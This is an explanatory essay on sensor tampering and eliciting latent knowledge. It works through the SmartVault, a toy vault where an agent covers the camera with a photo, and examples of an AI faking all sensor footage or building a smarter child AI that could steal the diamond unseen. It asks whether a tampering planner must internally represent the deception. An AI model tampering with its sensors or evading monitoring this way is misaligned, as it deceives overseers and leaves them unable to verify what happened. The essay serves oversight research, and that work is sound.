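# Must an agent that deliberately tampers with its sensors represent the gap between readings and reality?

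## Sensor tampering, and what it means to represent the gap

Sensor tampering happens when an AI system corrupts the measurements that people use to judge it. A system scored on a camera image, for example, can raise its score by doing the task or by interfering with the camera. Overseers who see only the image can't tell which happened, so tampering is an ongoing concern in AI safety. Some researchers are still hopeful, because they suggest that a system that plans to fool a camera must have a model in which the image differs from what is in front of the camera. The system would then already contain the information that something is wrong, and people might be able to extract it. How far this inference holds depends on what kind of system does the tampering and on what it means to "contain" such information.

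The *reading* is what a sensor reports, and the *real state* is the fact it should track. A *gap* is a mismatch between the two, such as when a monitor shows a diamond but the vault is empty.

### The SmartVault

The best-known example is the SmartVault from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI works them. The core of the AI is a *predictor*, a learned model that forecasts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure goes through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage scores best.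 Together, the predictor and the search form a *planner*, a system that chooses actions by comparing their predicted consequences.

Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the footage. A sequence that tampers with the camera, or swaps the diamond for a fake, can produce footage just as good as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all. Intuitively, the predictor has information about the tampering, so they would rather train a *reporter*, a component that answers human questions from the predictor's internal state. *Latent knowledge* is information that a system relies on but that its overseers cannot see in its outputs. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report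 it honestly.

The SmartVault chooses its actions by looking ahead, but an agent can tamper with its sensors without doing so. A *policy* is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action, and anything that acts has one. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward signal, can produce a policy that involves no looking ahead, because it makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Here, a *habit* is a tendency to act that past reward has strengthened and that runs without predicting consequences. A habit so defined does not require a *world model*, meaning internal structure from which one could compute what actions do to the environment.

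The word "habit" comes from psychology, where it means an association between a stimulus and a response that builds up through long reward training. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe the two usual tests, in which experimenters either make the reward less desirable or arrange for the response to prevent it. A habit should mostly persist in either case. Animals seem to shift from goal-directed action to habit after enough training, but researchers have had difficulty reproducing this in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, also warn that if the reward hasn't lost its value, experimenters will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. So even when the definition is clear, behaviour may not show whether an action is habitual or goal-directed.

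### Tampering as a change in the sensor

In the SmartVault it is obvious what counts as tampering. A definition takes more care. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reading as

O = O(S; Θ)

where S is the state of the environment, O is the reading, and Θ is a parameter that fixes how the reading depends on the features of S that matter for the task. With a clean lens, Θ has a value at which the camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one. With a photo of a diamond over the lens, Θ has a value at which the camera shows a diamond whatever S may be. An action can therefore improve a reading by changing S or by changing Θ.

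Some changes to Θ are harmless. For example, a robot that turns its head changes how its picture of the room relates to the room. Everitt and colleagues therefore count an action as tampering only if it pushes Θ outside its intended range.

They illustrate this with a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves around and pushes rocks and diamonds. The task is to bring diamonds to a goal area, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear there in the agent's latest observation, which covers only four squares. Each visit to one special square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and each visit to another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and a fifth fake clears them all. The most rewarding policy is to cover all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area.

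A photo in front of a lens counts as tampering only relative to the features that matter for the task, as the same paper notes. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so relative to the full physical state nothing about it has changed. The fake diamond in the SmartVault is a harder case. If the relevant feature is "a real diamond is in the vault", the swap breaks the link between feature and picture, but if it is "something diamond-shaped is on the pedestal", the picture remains accurate. Θ therefore depends partly on a human decision about what the camera is for, and a system trained on camera pictures may not divide up the world in the same way.

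The gridworld has a causal path from action to Θ to reading to reward. From this, Everitt and colleagues conclude only that an agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that tampering may be a useful means to reward, because diagrams of this sort can rule out such goals but can't establish them. An agent can even have a reason not to tamper, since covering a camera it steers by deprives it of information it may need.

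### A toy vault

Suppose an agent makes one decision about a vault, choosing among three actions. Its reward is 1 if the camera then shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't.

WAIT does nothing, and the diamond survives with probability 0.5. GUARD protects it, and it survives with probability 0.7. Under both, the camera shows whether the diamond is still there. COVER puts a photo of the diamond in front of the lens but doesn't guard the diamond, so it survives with probability 0.5, as under WAIT. The photo stays up with probability 0.99, independently of what happens to the diamond, and if it falls, the camera shows the actual scene. The expected reward of COVER is therefore 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

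| Action | Diamond still there | Camera shows a diamond (expected reward) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GUARD | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| COVER | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

The owner wants GUARD, but the reward is much higher for COVER. The last column is the chance that the photo stays up *and* the diamond goes, 0.99 × 0.5. It is well below 1 because tampering doesn't always create a gap. Half the time the diamond is still there behind the photo, and the reading happens to be right. But as long as the photo holds, COVER always breaks the connection between the reading and the diamond. An owner who knows that the AI chose COVER and sees a diamond on the screen should put the chance that it is there at 0.5/0.995, or about 0.503, almost the same as with no camera.

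### Decodable, used, reportable

Suppose a trained system picks COVER. Saying that it "represents the gap" could mean that the gap is *decodable*, so that an outside observer can read it from the system's internal activity. It could also mean that the gap is *used*, so that altering this information inside the system would alter its choice, or that the gap is *reportable*, so that the system would describe it if asked.

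A similar ambiguity arises outside AI. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation. They distinguish information that is present, information in a form that something could use, and information that has downstream effects. Their scheme has no separate level for reporting, which is what ultimately matters for ELK.

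They also point out that whether a format is usable depends on who is decoding it. An encrypted file represents its contents only for someone with the key. In the toy vault, an observer who knows how the vault works and sees that the system has selected COVER can work out that there is a 0.495 chance of a gap, but the observer supplies nearly all of the knowledge. Decodability is evidence about the system only if the decoder is too simple to infer the gap itself.

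Researchers usually use a linear probe. A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at some layer, W and b are learned weights, and g turns the result into a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, cautions that high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

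Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case where information could be decoded from parts of a network that did not affect its answer, while parts that did affect the answer could be hard to decode. They trained a vision network to count the squares and rectangles in an image, which it learned to do perfectly. The network processes an image as a grid of patches, plus one summary token from which it takes its answer. In the final layers, a linear probe on a single patch containing an object could recover the count for the whole image with over 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, they copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another image with a different count. Copying those final-layer patches did not change the answer, but copying the summary token at that depth flipped it. In the middle layers, copying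 patches could shift the answer even when the probe recovered the count from them poorly.

The network clearly does use the count, but not the copy that Huang and Chang found in those patches. Their result still shows that being able to decode information from a network doesn't establish that the network uses that copy. If a probe finds the gap inside a tampering system, it may also have found an unused copy.

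A system's choices can also depend on information that is missing from its descriptions of itself. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a language model to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden weights on five attributes. For example, Gregor Samsa might weigh noise and price when choosing a washing machine. The training data contained only choices, never the weights. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences behind the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the preferences it described when asked correlated at only about 0.25 with those it acted on. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to describe its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues traced the change partly to the learned preferences moving to earlier layers, where they suspect the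 model's existing mechanisms for putting information into words could use them.

That improvement shows that "could report" is ambiguous, because a system may be unable to report something as it stands but able to after some training. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked each whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. But in the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the change, linear probes detected it with 95.8% and 75% accuracy, and a model that Ferrara trained specifically to report such changes was right in all 200 test cases. A reporter in the ELK sense is an attempt to get reports through training, so a tampering system's failure to report the gap without that training doesn't show that the attempt would fail.

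### What "deliberately" adds

A system tampers deliberately when it chooses an action *because of* the action's effect on the reading. Tampering can also be accidental, as when a robot arm reaching for the alarm knocks the camera askew and so changes Θ.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define precisely what it means to act because of an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to lead to the same outcome. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still set the fire, so destroying it is a side effect.

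The toy vault works the same way. If the camera were guaranteed to show a diamond under GUARD, GUARD would earn 1 and the agent would have no reason left to prefer COVER, so it intends the reading. If instead the diamond were guaranteed to fare as badly under GUARD as it does under COVER, GUARD would earn only 0.5 and the agent would still prefer COVER, so the danger to the diamond is a side-effect, like Alice's car.

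Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition of intention, an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. In the toy vault, the reward depends only on the reading, not on the gap between the reading and the real state. So under this definition, an agent can deliberately fool the camera without intending the gap. The definition doesn't determine whether the agent must still represent the gap in order to choose COVER.

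It is less clear whether a habit can be deliberate. The definition above refers to the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect, and an agent acting from habit may have none. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, on which an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin right in front of the agent, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in varied places did adapt. A fixed habit of covering the camera fails this test, because the agent would still reach for the photo even if the monitor were rigged to show a diamond no matter what.

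However, the process that trained the agent did adapt. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy frozen after training generally doesn't qualify, but the training process does, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The paper treats a thermostat together with its designers the same way. On that view, a habit of covering the camera might count as deliberate if we include the training process, but not if we consider only the finished network. This matters for ELK because overseers would probe the finished network, which may not represent the gap if all the adaptation happened during training.

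## The argument that a planner must model its own tampering

To choose actions by their consequences, a planner only needs forecasts of what it will observe. Everitt and colleagues write the model behind these forecasts as

P(future observations | past observations, past actions, policy)

and no state of the world appears in it. The definition of planning therefore doesn't settle whether a planner that tampers with its camera must model the tampering. If it must, the reason is that it couldn't get its forecasts right in any other way.

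Christiano and colleagues take this line about the SmartVault. The predictor correctly forecasts how a complicated sequence of actions will end. Intuitively, they write, it seems to "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't have forecast the picture after the camera stopped showing the room. They keep the quotation marks around "know" and don't offer a formal definition. Written out in steps, the argument is:

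1. The planner ranks action sequences by the readings that its predictor forecasts for them, and carries out the one with the best forecast.
2. It carries out a complicated sequence that tampers with the camera, and the forecast is correct: the camera shows a diamond.
3. After the tampering, what the camera shows depends on the tampering and not on the diamond.
4. A predictor that worked out the picture from the state of the diamond would therefore get it right only by luck.
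5. So something inside the predictor must differ between this sequence and an honest one that also ends with a diamond on the screen.

Taken literally, step 5 is trivial, because the action sequence is one of the predictor's inputs and something inside the predictor therefore differs when the sequence differs. The conclusion is interesting only if it means that the predictor itself computes something that stands for the tampering, such as a value that changes whenever the camera stops showing the room, whichever actions caused it.

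### The version with a Bayes net

Christiano and colleagues also give a more exact version, in which the predictor is a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, connected by arrows, with a rule for how probable each node's values are given the nodes that point to it. Some nodes might be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room and others as fine as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the nodes for the actions and the footage so far, infers the joint probability distribution over all the others, and reads off the rest of the footage. Christiano and colleagues say that if it predicts footage of a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering "must be reflected somehow in the inferred joint distribution".

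The toy vault is small enough for us to write out this distribution. Besides the action, it needs one node each for the photo, the diamond and the camera.

| Photo over lens | Diamond | Camera shows | Probability under GUARD | Probability under COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | There | Diamond | 0 | 0.495 |
| Yes | Gone | Diamond | 0 | 0.495 |
| No | There | Diamond | 0.7 | 0.005 |
| No | Gone | Empty vault | 0.3 | 0.005 |

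Adding up the rows where the camera shows a diamond gives 0.7 for GUARD and 0.995 for COVER, as before. The rows now also show why the totals differ, because the chance that a photo covers the lens is 0 under GUARD and 0.99 under COVER. The row with the photo up and the diamond gone represents the gap between the reading and reality.

The "must" is justified for a predictor like this, but it follows almost directly from the set-up, in which the predictor already forecasts a diamond *because of* the tampering. The claim doesn't cover a predictor that reaches the same forecast in some other way. Christiano and colleagues don't think real predictors are Bayes nets anyway. They expect a trained model to be messy, and to use simple heuristics and correlations alongside anything that resembles inference.

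The Bayes net is a test case for methods of training a reporter. If a method produces a dishonest reporter even when the predictor plainly has the information, the method isn't good enough. This test requires only one possible predictor that knows about the tampering. But reading out what planners know will catch every tampering planner only if all of them know about the tampering. That is a much stronger claim, and the Bayes net doesn't support it.

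### A planner with no camera in its model

In fact the stronger claim is false. Suppose the predictor in the toy vault is a bare table:

| Action | Chance that the camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|
| WAIT | 0.5 |
| GUARD | 0.7 |
| COVER | 0.995 |

Someone could fill in this table by trying each action a few thousand times and counting. The agent looks up the three numbers and takes the action with the largest, so it chooses COVER. It is a planner because it compares predicted consequences, and its forecast is correct. It also counts as tampering deliberately under Ward and colleagues' definition. But the table has no entry for the diamond, the photo or the lens, so nobody could infer the gap between readings and reality from the table without already knowing what COVER does.

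So a planner doesn't have to represent its own tampering just because it plans. The table works without such a representation because there are only three actions and the agent has had plenty of experience with each. The argument therefore depends on the word "complicated" in step 2.

### The confused model

The table doesn't explain why COVER works. A model could also contain a false explanation. Christiano debated this possibility with David Dalrymple, a researcher who posts as davidad, in the online comments on the ELK report in December 2021. Christiano had described an extreme form of tampering, in which a box simulates an ordinary-looking world and feeds the result to the camera. In his view, the model knows about the corruption in the sense that it reasoned about how the tampering works to predict the outcome.

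Davidad agreed that some models might predict it that way. But others might represent the same actions as leading to the good state, with no separate state for "tampered". If a robot trained without any predictive model tampered with its sensors, he would probably describe the robot as believing that things had gone well.

Christiano accepted that confused models are possible but doubted that a planner with such a model could tamper successfully. He argued that whether tampering works depends on different details than whether the task succeeds, so a planner that searched for ways to protect the diamond, and was wrong about some of them, would have no reason to get the details of the tampering right. He didn't think the objection was a big problem, though he allowed that he might be missing something.

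davidad's confused model works perfectly well in the toy vault as it stands. If the model assumes that COVER protects the diamond with probability 0.995 and that the camera always shows the truth, an agent using it correctly forecasts 0.995 for COVER and chooses COVER. This doesn't refute Christiano, because COVER is something the agent either does or doesn't do, with no details to get wrong.

### The vault at night

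Suppose the camera switches to infrared at night, which gives the agent something to get wrong. The photo's ink is invisible in infrared, so the camera records a blank sheet. WAIT and GUARD work as they do by day. COVER now produces a picture of a diamond only if the photo falls (probability 0.01) and the diamond is still there (probability 0.5), so its chance of a good reading drops from 0.995 to 0.005.

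Three agents have learned about the vault only during the day. The first uses the bare table, the second uses the confused model, and the third uses a model of the camera that separately represents whether something is in front of the lens and how it looks in a given light. The third agent has also learned from other printed objects that this kind of ink disappears in infrared.

| What the agent uses | Forecast for COVER at night | Choice at night | True chance of a good reading |
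|---|---|---|---|
| Bare table | 0.995 | COVER | 0.005 |
| Confused model | 0.995 | COVER | 0.005 |
| Model of the camera | 0.005 | GUARD | 0.7 |

By day, the three agents make indistinguishable choices. At night, the table fails because it doesn't take the light into account, and the confused model fails because it treats COVER as a way of protecting a diamond, and a protected diamond would show up as clearly in infrared as it does by day.

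The agent may also have to choose an ink. Carbon ink shows up in infrared, so a photo printed with it would fool the camera at night too. An agent with a model of the camera can work this out before it tries carbon ink. An agent with the confused model would choose an ink at random, because ink has nothing to do with keeping thieves away from a diamond. This is what Christiano meant about details. If a tampering plan depended on ten such choices, each with two options and no effect on the diamond's safety, an agent choosing at random would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

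The confused model could still make correct forecasts if it had a false belief for each of the ten choices, such as that carbon ink frightens off burglars after dark. But its variable for "the diamond is safe" would then have to respond to the ink, the light and everything else that the faked picture depends on, so it would in effect be a mislabeled model of the camera. Christiano's reply therefore shows that a planner which tampers well in unfamiliar conditions must keep track of what the tampering depends on, but it doesn't show that the planner has a correct idea of what has happened to the diamond.

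### Success as the evidence

The strength of the argument therefore depends on what the planner does. Repeating a familiar trick is hardly any evidence that the planner has a model, but getting a new trick right on the first attempt is a good deal of evidence, and more if the trick has many steps. With three possible actions at each step, there are about 3.5 billion twenty-step sequences, so no agent could have tried more than a small fraction of them and recorded the results.

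A remark by Christiano and colleagues about faked scenes supports the same conclusion. If someone replaces the people in front of a camera with moving pictures, the result could look like almost anything. It looks like people going about their normal business only because someone worked hard to make it look that way. Likewise, most ways of interfering with a camera would give a black screen or a picture that no owner would mistake for the vault. A planner that reliably finds one of the few ways that produce a convincing picture must have some information about which those are.

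A predictor can have that information without understanding the mechanism. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, repeatedly accessing one location in a computer's memory can corrupt neighbouring locations, as a first step towards corrupting the camera. A person who notices the repeated access but doesn't see its significance puts the chance of tampering at 1%, and the chance that the diamond will look safe at 2%. The predictor puts these at 49% and 50%. If the predictor is right, it has information that the person lacks. Christiano and colleagues stipulate that it understands the mechanism, but a predictor could also reach 50% from a long record in which about half the cases of repeated access ended with a diamond on the screen. One could test this by rearranging the memory so that different locations are neighbours. A predictor that modelled the memory would change its forecast,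 while one that relied on the record would still forecast 50%.

In the same 2021 comments, Christiano explained that he expects planners to tamper because honest success gets harder as tasks become more sophisticated, while tampering stays about equally hard. If he is right, tampering may be one of the easier things a very capable system does, and the argument is weakest when tampering is easy and familiar. Overseers could partly address this weakness by changing their sensors in ways the planner hasn't met before. If the tampering still worked after such a change, that would be much better evidence that the planner models its own tampering, though the overseers would first have to detect it.

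### What the model has to track

If a planner passes every test of this kind, one can draw the *weak conclusion* that its model tracks whatever determines the reading, which in the toy vault is the photo, the ink and the light. The *strong conclusion* would be that the model also tracks the real state during the tampering, so that it contains an estimate of whether the diamond is still behind the photo.

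People who write about latent knowledge often have the strong conclusion in mind. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), for example, describes the ELK predictor's latent knowledge as its "internal understanding of the actual state of the world". But the weak conclusion would still be useful. Christiano and colleagues point out that if evaluators could ask whether the video shows what is really happening in the room, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan. They wouldn't need to know how the tampering worked.

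The steps of the argument support only the weak conclusion. To see why, let *d* be the probability that the diamond survives under COVER. By day,

P(camera shows a diamond) = 0.99 + 0.01*d*

P(gap) = 0.99(1 − *d*)

In the original example *d* is 0.5, so COVER gives a 0.995 chance of a good reading and a 0.495 chance of a gap. Suppose instead that the agent has no idea what *d* is. As *d* goes from 0 to 1, COVER's chance of a good reading rises only from 0.99 to 1, while its chance of a gap falls from 0.99 to 0. GUARD gives a 0.7 chance of a good reading, so an agent that cares only about the reading will choose COVER whatever *d* is, and would gain nothing from working *d* out. It does need to know the chance that the photo stays up, which is 0.99.

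The agent probably has a variable for the diamond, because it also has to forecast the camera's readings under WAIT and GUARD, when the camera shows the real diamond. But it doesn't need that variable to be correct under COVER, the one case in which the owner can't check the diamond by looking at the screen. A model might therefore stop tracking the real state as soon as something covers the lens.

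Christiano and colleagues' own informal tests for knowledge also support this conclusion. They suggest that one sign a model knows a fact is that its output scores much better than it would have if the fact were false. By this test, a forecast of 0.995 for COVER is a sign that the agent knows about the photo, because the forecast would have scored poorly with nothing over the lens. It isn't a sign that the agent knows the diamond is missing. If anything, the forecast does slightly worse when the diamond is gone, because the photo may fall and reveal an empty vault. Christiano and colleagues don't treat these tests as necessary conditions for knowledge, so the agent might still know that the diamond is missing, but its success with the camera doesn't show that it does.

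How much the two conclusions differ depends on the kind of tampering. If the plan is to remove the diamond and leave a convincing fake, Christiano and colleagues think it "very likely" that the predictor understands that the diamond isn't in the room. That seems reasonable, since removing the diamond is one of the steps the predictor has to follow. A plan to put a photo over the lens doesn't include removing the diamond.

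Researchers who build test cases for ELK run into the same problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the diamond vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that contains a diamond object, and a protector and a robber each run some code that may change it. Three checks then measure the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and print a description of them. Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of such checks. They tried to design the data so that a model would have to compute whether the diamond is there in order to predict the results, but they acknowledge that no simple test can confirm that a model does this.

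One of their own examples shows how a model might avoid it. The protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond to pass the hardness check, and replaces the code behind the other two checks so that they always return the results a diamond would produce. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three checks still come out as if it were there. To predict this, a model has to notice that the protector replaced two of the checks, which is the weak conclusion. For the hardness check, it only has to know that the vault held two equally hard objects and that the robber took one of them. It could predict all three results correctly without determining which one the robber took.

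### When the real state has to matter

An agent has a reason to track the real state behind a corrupted sensor if its success depends on that state. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. It learns that the station's anemometer, which measures wind, has jammed and will always show "no wind". If other people check its answers against a different station, the best it can do is ignore the wind reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements, or from how windy it usually is. Such an agent has an estimate of the real wind that differs from the reading, so the strong conclusion holds for it.

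Friedl and colleagues also describe a simpler way of scoring the same agent, which rewards it for repeating what the report shows. The best answer is then "no wind". The agent may know that the anemometer has jammed, but it would get no reward for estimating the real wind.

Agents that learn from sensor readings are normally in this second position, even when their designers care only about the world outside. *environmental goals* gives the example of someone who wants an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI receives only video of the room and a reward signal from a person who is watching. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's alternative of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the underlying state. The agent would need to have such beliefs, and the reward function would have to interpret them accurately, so its designers would need to know which part of the agent's internal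 state represents the apricot.

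## What a tampering planner can leave out of its model

An agent rewarded based on its sensor readings needs to model the real state only as far as that state affects later readings, and tampering weakens that effect. Once a photo of the diamond covers the camera lens, a competent planner may be able to stop keeping track of the diamond itself.

### States with equal futures

Take two states of the vault, s and s′. They have *equal futures* if, for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ and every sequence of readings o₁, …, oₙ, of any length,

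P(o₁, …, oₙ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) = P(o₁, …, oₙ | s′, a₁, …, aₙ)

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes each such comparison as a test of how probable a sequence of observations is, given fixed future actions. States with equal futures give the same probability in every test.

A model can merge two such states by deleting s′ and redirecting all transitions into it to s. Its forecasts stay the same. So does the reward that an agent can earn by planning with it, as long as the reward depends only on readings and actions. The agent chooses actions based on past readings, so if the readings are equally probable from s and s′, its choices are too. If reward depends on anything else, merging the states can reduce it. For example, people check the answers of the weather agent described by Friedl and colleagues against a second station, so the agent would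 lose reward if it merged "calm" with "windy", even though its own jammed anemometer gives the same reading in both.

Now suppose that the photo in the toy vault never falls and that no action can remove it. The states "photo up, diamond there" and "photo up, diamond gone" then both give a picture of a diamond forever, whatever the agent does, so the model can merge them. The difference between those two states is the gap between readings and reality, so a model that merges them predicts every reading correctly but doesn't represent whether the reading is true.

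The model can't merge "photo up" with "no photo, diamond there", though, because without the photo, the picture will change if a thief takes the diamond. So the model must still represent the photo, as the weak conclusion says, but it can leave out the diamond behind it.

### What the results on merging prove

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study merging for a different purpose. They want to build simulated environments for testing AI systems before deployment, and to make the simulations as efficient as possible without changing anything the AI could notice. In their terms, an *interface* is the full set of probabilities of outcomes given actions, and a *world model* is any hidden process that generates it. Many world models can generate the same interface.

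Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot with a deck of 13 cards, which has 13!, or about six billion, possible arrangements. The robot can shuffle the deck or move the top card to the bottom, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. They replace the arrangements with a count of the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13², or 169, states. Strictly speaking, the robot also needs the order of the colours once it starts seeing the same cards again, but that takes at most about 16,000 states. Either way, the smaller model has no variable for where any particular card is.

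Nobody can check infinitely many futures one at a time, so Rosas and colleagues use a condition that covers a single step. States may go into the same group if, under each action, they give the same probabilities for the next outcome and then for the next group. They prove that merging the states in each group leaves the interface unchanged. This holds however intelligent the agent is, because the interface already includes everything the agent could ever observe.

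Merging doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. It removes a state that exactly matches another state. But a state is also redundant if its futures are a weighted combination of several others', and merging leaves that state in place. Allowing negative "probabilities" makes it possible to remove this redundancy in every case, but the model's states then no longer describe ways the world might be. Rosas and colleagues call this a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. For ELK, a highly compressed predictor might therefore forecast readings correctly without containing anything interpretable as the chance that the diamond is gone.

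A model is *predictive* if its states carry no information about future outcomes beyond what the record of past actions and outcomes provides. Merging states in a predictive model always leads to the same smallest model, the ε-transducer, which puts two histories in the same state exactly when they give the same forecasts under all future actions. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) likewise distinguishes predictive models, which have a unique minimum, from ordinary ones, which can have several.

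This result applies most directly to the SmartVault's predictor, which receives only the footage and the actions. Suppose that in one history the camera films a thief leaving with the diamond before the perfect photo goes up, and in another the diamond is still on its pedestal when the photo goes up. From then on, the predicted footage in both histories shows a diamond forever, so the smallest predictive model puts them in the same state and keeps no record of the theft, even though the camera filmed it.

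These theorems establish what a model can leave out, but a trained network may not leave all of it out. A network with spare capacity may keep the diamond variable because training puts no pressure on it to drop the variable. In the photo case, keeping it may even be simpler. The model already needs a rule for how thieves take diamonds when the lens is clear, and it would need an extra rule to stop applying that one when the photo goes up.

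### Into the Matrix

A simulation gives a model more reason to leave things out than a photo does. A photo never changes, but a predictor must forecast the events in a simulated vault. Adam Shimi's post *Is ELK enough?* (15 February 2022), based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, explores this case. It asks whether a perfect solution to ELK would always tell us where the diamond is at the end of a plan.

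In the first example, the AI tampers with every sensor in a way that the sensors can't detect. From then on, the sensors show what they would have shown if the AI had done nothing. Shimi calls this "going into the matrix". The AI can then do anything, including removing the diamond, as long as it never undoes the tampering. The plan contains enough information to work out what happens to the diamond, so one hopes an honest reporter would answer "no" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault after a plan that removes it.

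But the predictor might stop tracking the physical diamond after the tampering, because that diamond will never affect another reading. To forecast the footage, it only has to track the simulated diamond, which behaves as the real one would have if the AI had done nothing. The predictor could therefore reuse its one diamond variable for the simulated diamond. An honest reporter would then answer "yes" whether or not the physical diamond is still there, because the predictor has no other diamond variable to read.

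Shimi says such predictors are possible, forecast accurately, and are somewhat more efficient than predictors that track both diamonds, but doesn't say they are likely. The possibility alone matters for ELK because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training shapes the predictor.

The lazy predictor must still register that the AI has entered the simulation, because it can stop tracking the physical diamond only if the AI isn't coming back out. An honest reporter could therefore usefully answer "Have the sensors been tampered with?"

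The equal-futures test gives another reason. Suppose the AI switches off the lights. In an ordinary vault the picture goes dark, but in Shimi's matrix the sensors keep showing a lit room, because that is what they would have shown if the AI had done nothing. A predictor that didn't distinguish the two situations would get one of them wrong.

This second reason depends on a detail of Shimi's example. If the simulation also responded to the AI's actions exactly as the real vault would, and nothing could end it, the simulated vault and the real one would have equal futures. A predictor could then merge them and treat entering the simulation as an action that changes nothing. It would still have to distinguish action sequences that build a working simulation from those that fail, but after a success it could discard the fact that the AI had built one. This is an extreme case, because a simulation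 that good is much harder to build than a fixed feed.

### The child AI

In Shimi's second example, the plan creates a child AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't work out what the child will do, but it can tell that the footage will look as if nothing had happened. Shimi's comparison is a chess game with Magnus Carlsen, in which an ordinary player can't foresee his individual moves but can be nearly certain of losing.

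A lazy predictor might stop tracking what happens in the vault after the child AI is created. The child could protect the diamond, or it could steal the diamond and fake the footage. If the footage is the same in both cases no matter what else the first AI does, the predictor can merge the two possibilities. It then has no variable for whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, so an honest reporter might also answer "no" when asked whether anyone has. Shimi is less sure of this step than of the one about the diamond, but finds it plausible.

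The predictor still has to represent that the child exists and can keep the screen looking normal, because most things a plan could build wouldn't produce the right footage. Shimi therefore suggests another question that might expose the plan, which is whether it builds a child AI that *could* tamper with the sensors.

So a question about a diamond was replaced by one about sensors, and then by one about another AI's abilities. Shimi worries that there may be many more cases like these, and that overseers would have to know all the right questions in advance. The two examples show that an honest reporter can give a false answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" even when the vault, the diamond and the meaning of the question are all clear. They don't show that the right question doesn't exist.

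One commenter objected that if an AI doesn't know some fact, it can't use that fact against anyone. Shimi replied that the component that proposes plans might know things the predictor doesn't, and agreed that the examples are a problem only for overseers who can't inspect that component.

### Tampering that could come undone

All these mergers require that the physical diamond never affects another reading. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, davidad argued that this condition will often fail. A model that reasons correctly will account for the possibility that something could remove the device feeding it false pictures. It will then predict sudden, strange changes in its readings more often than it would in an ordinary vault, so its predictions for the two situations will differ. Christiano generally agreed. He considered tampering that never gives any later sign "pretty unrealistic"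 and thought more realistic kinds should be much easier to catch.

The toy vault shows this if we add an action, UNCOVER, that takes the photo down. The camera then shows a diamond with probability 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is gone. A predictor that has merged the two states can't get both forecasts right. This is true however well the photo stays up by itself, because two states have equal futures only if those futures match under *every* action sequence, including those the agent would never choose.

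A planner that cares only about the reading has less need to distinguish the two states. Leaving the photo up gives it at least a 0.99 chance of a good reading, while taking the photo down gives it a chance of 1 at best. It should therefore leave the photo up unless it is almost certain that the diamond is there, and even if it is certain, it gains at most 0.01 by taking the photo down. So the reason to distinguish the states comes mostly from the predictor's training, and depends on how often the training data include photos coming down. If the data never include this, a predictor can fit all of them with the two states merged.

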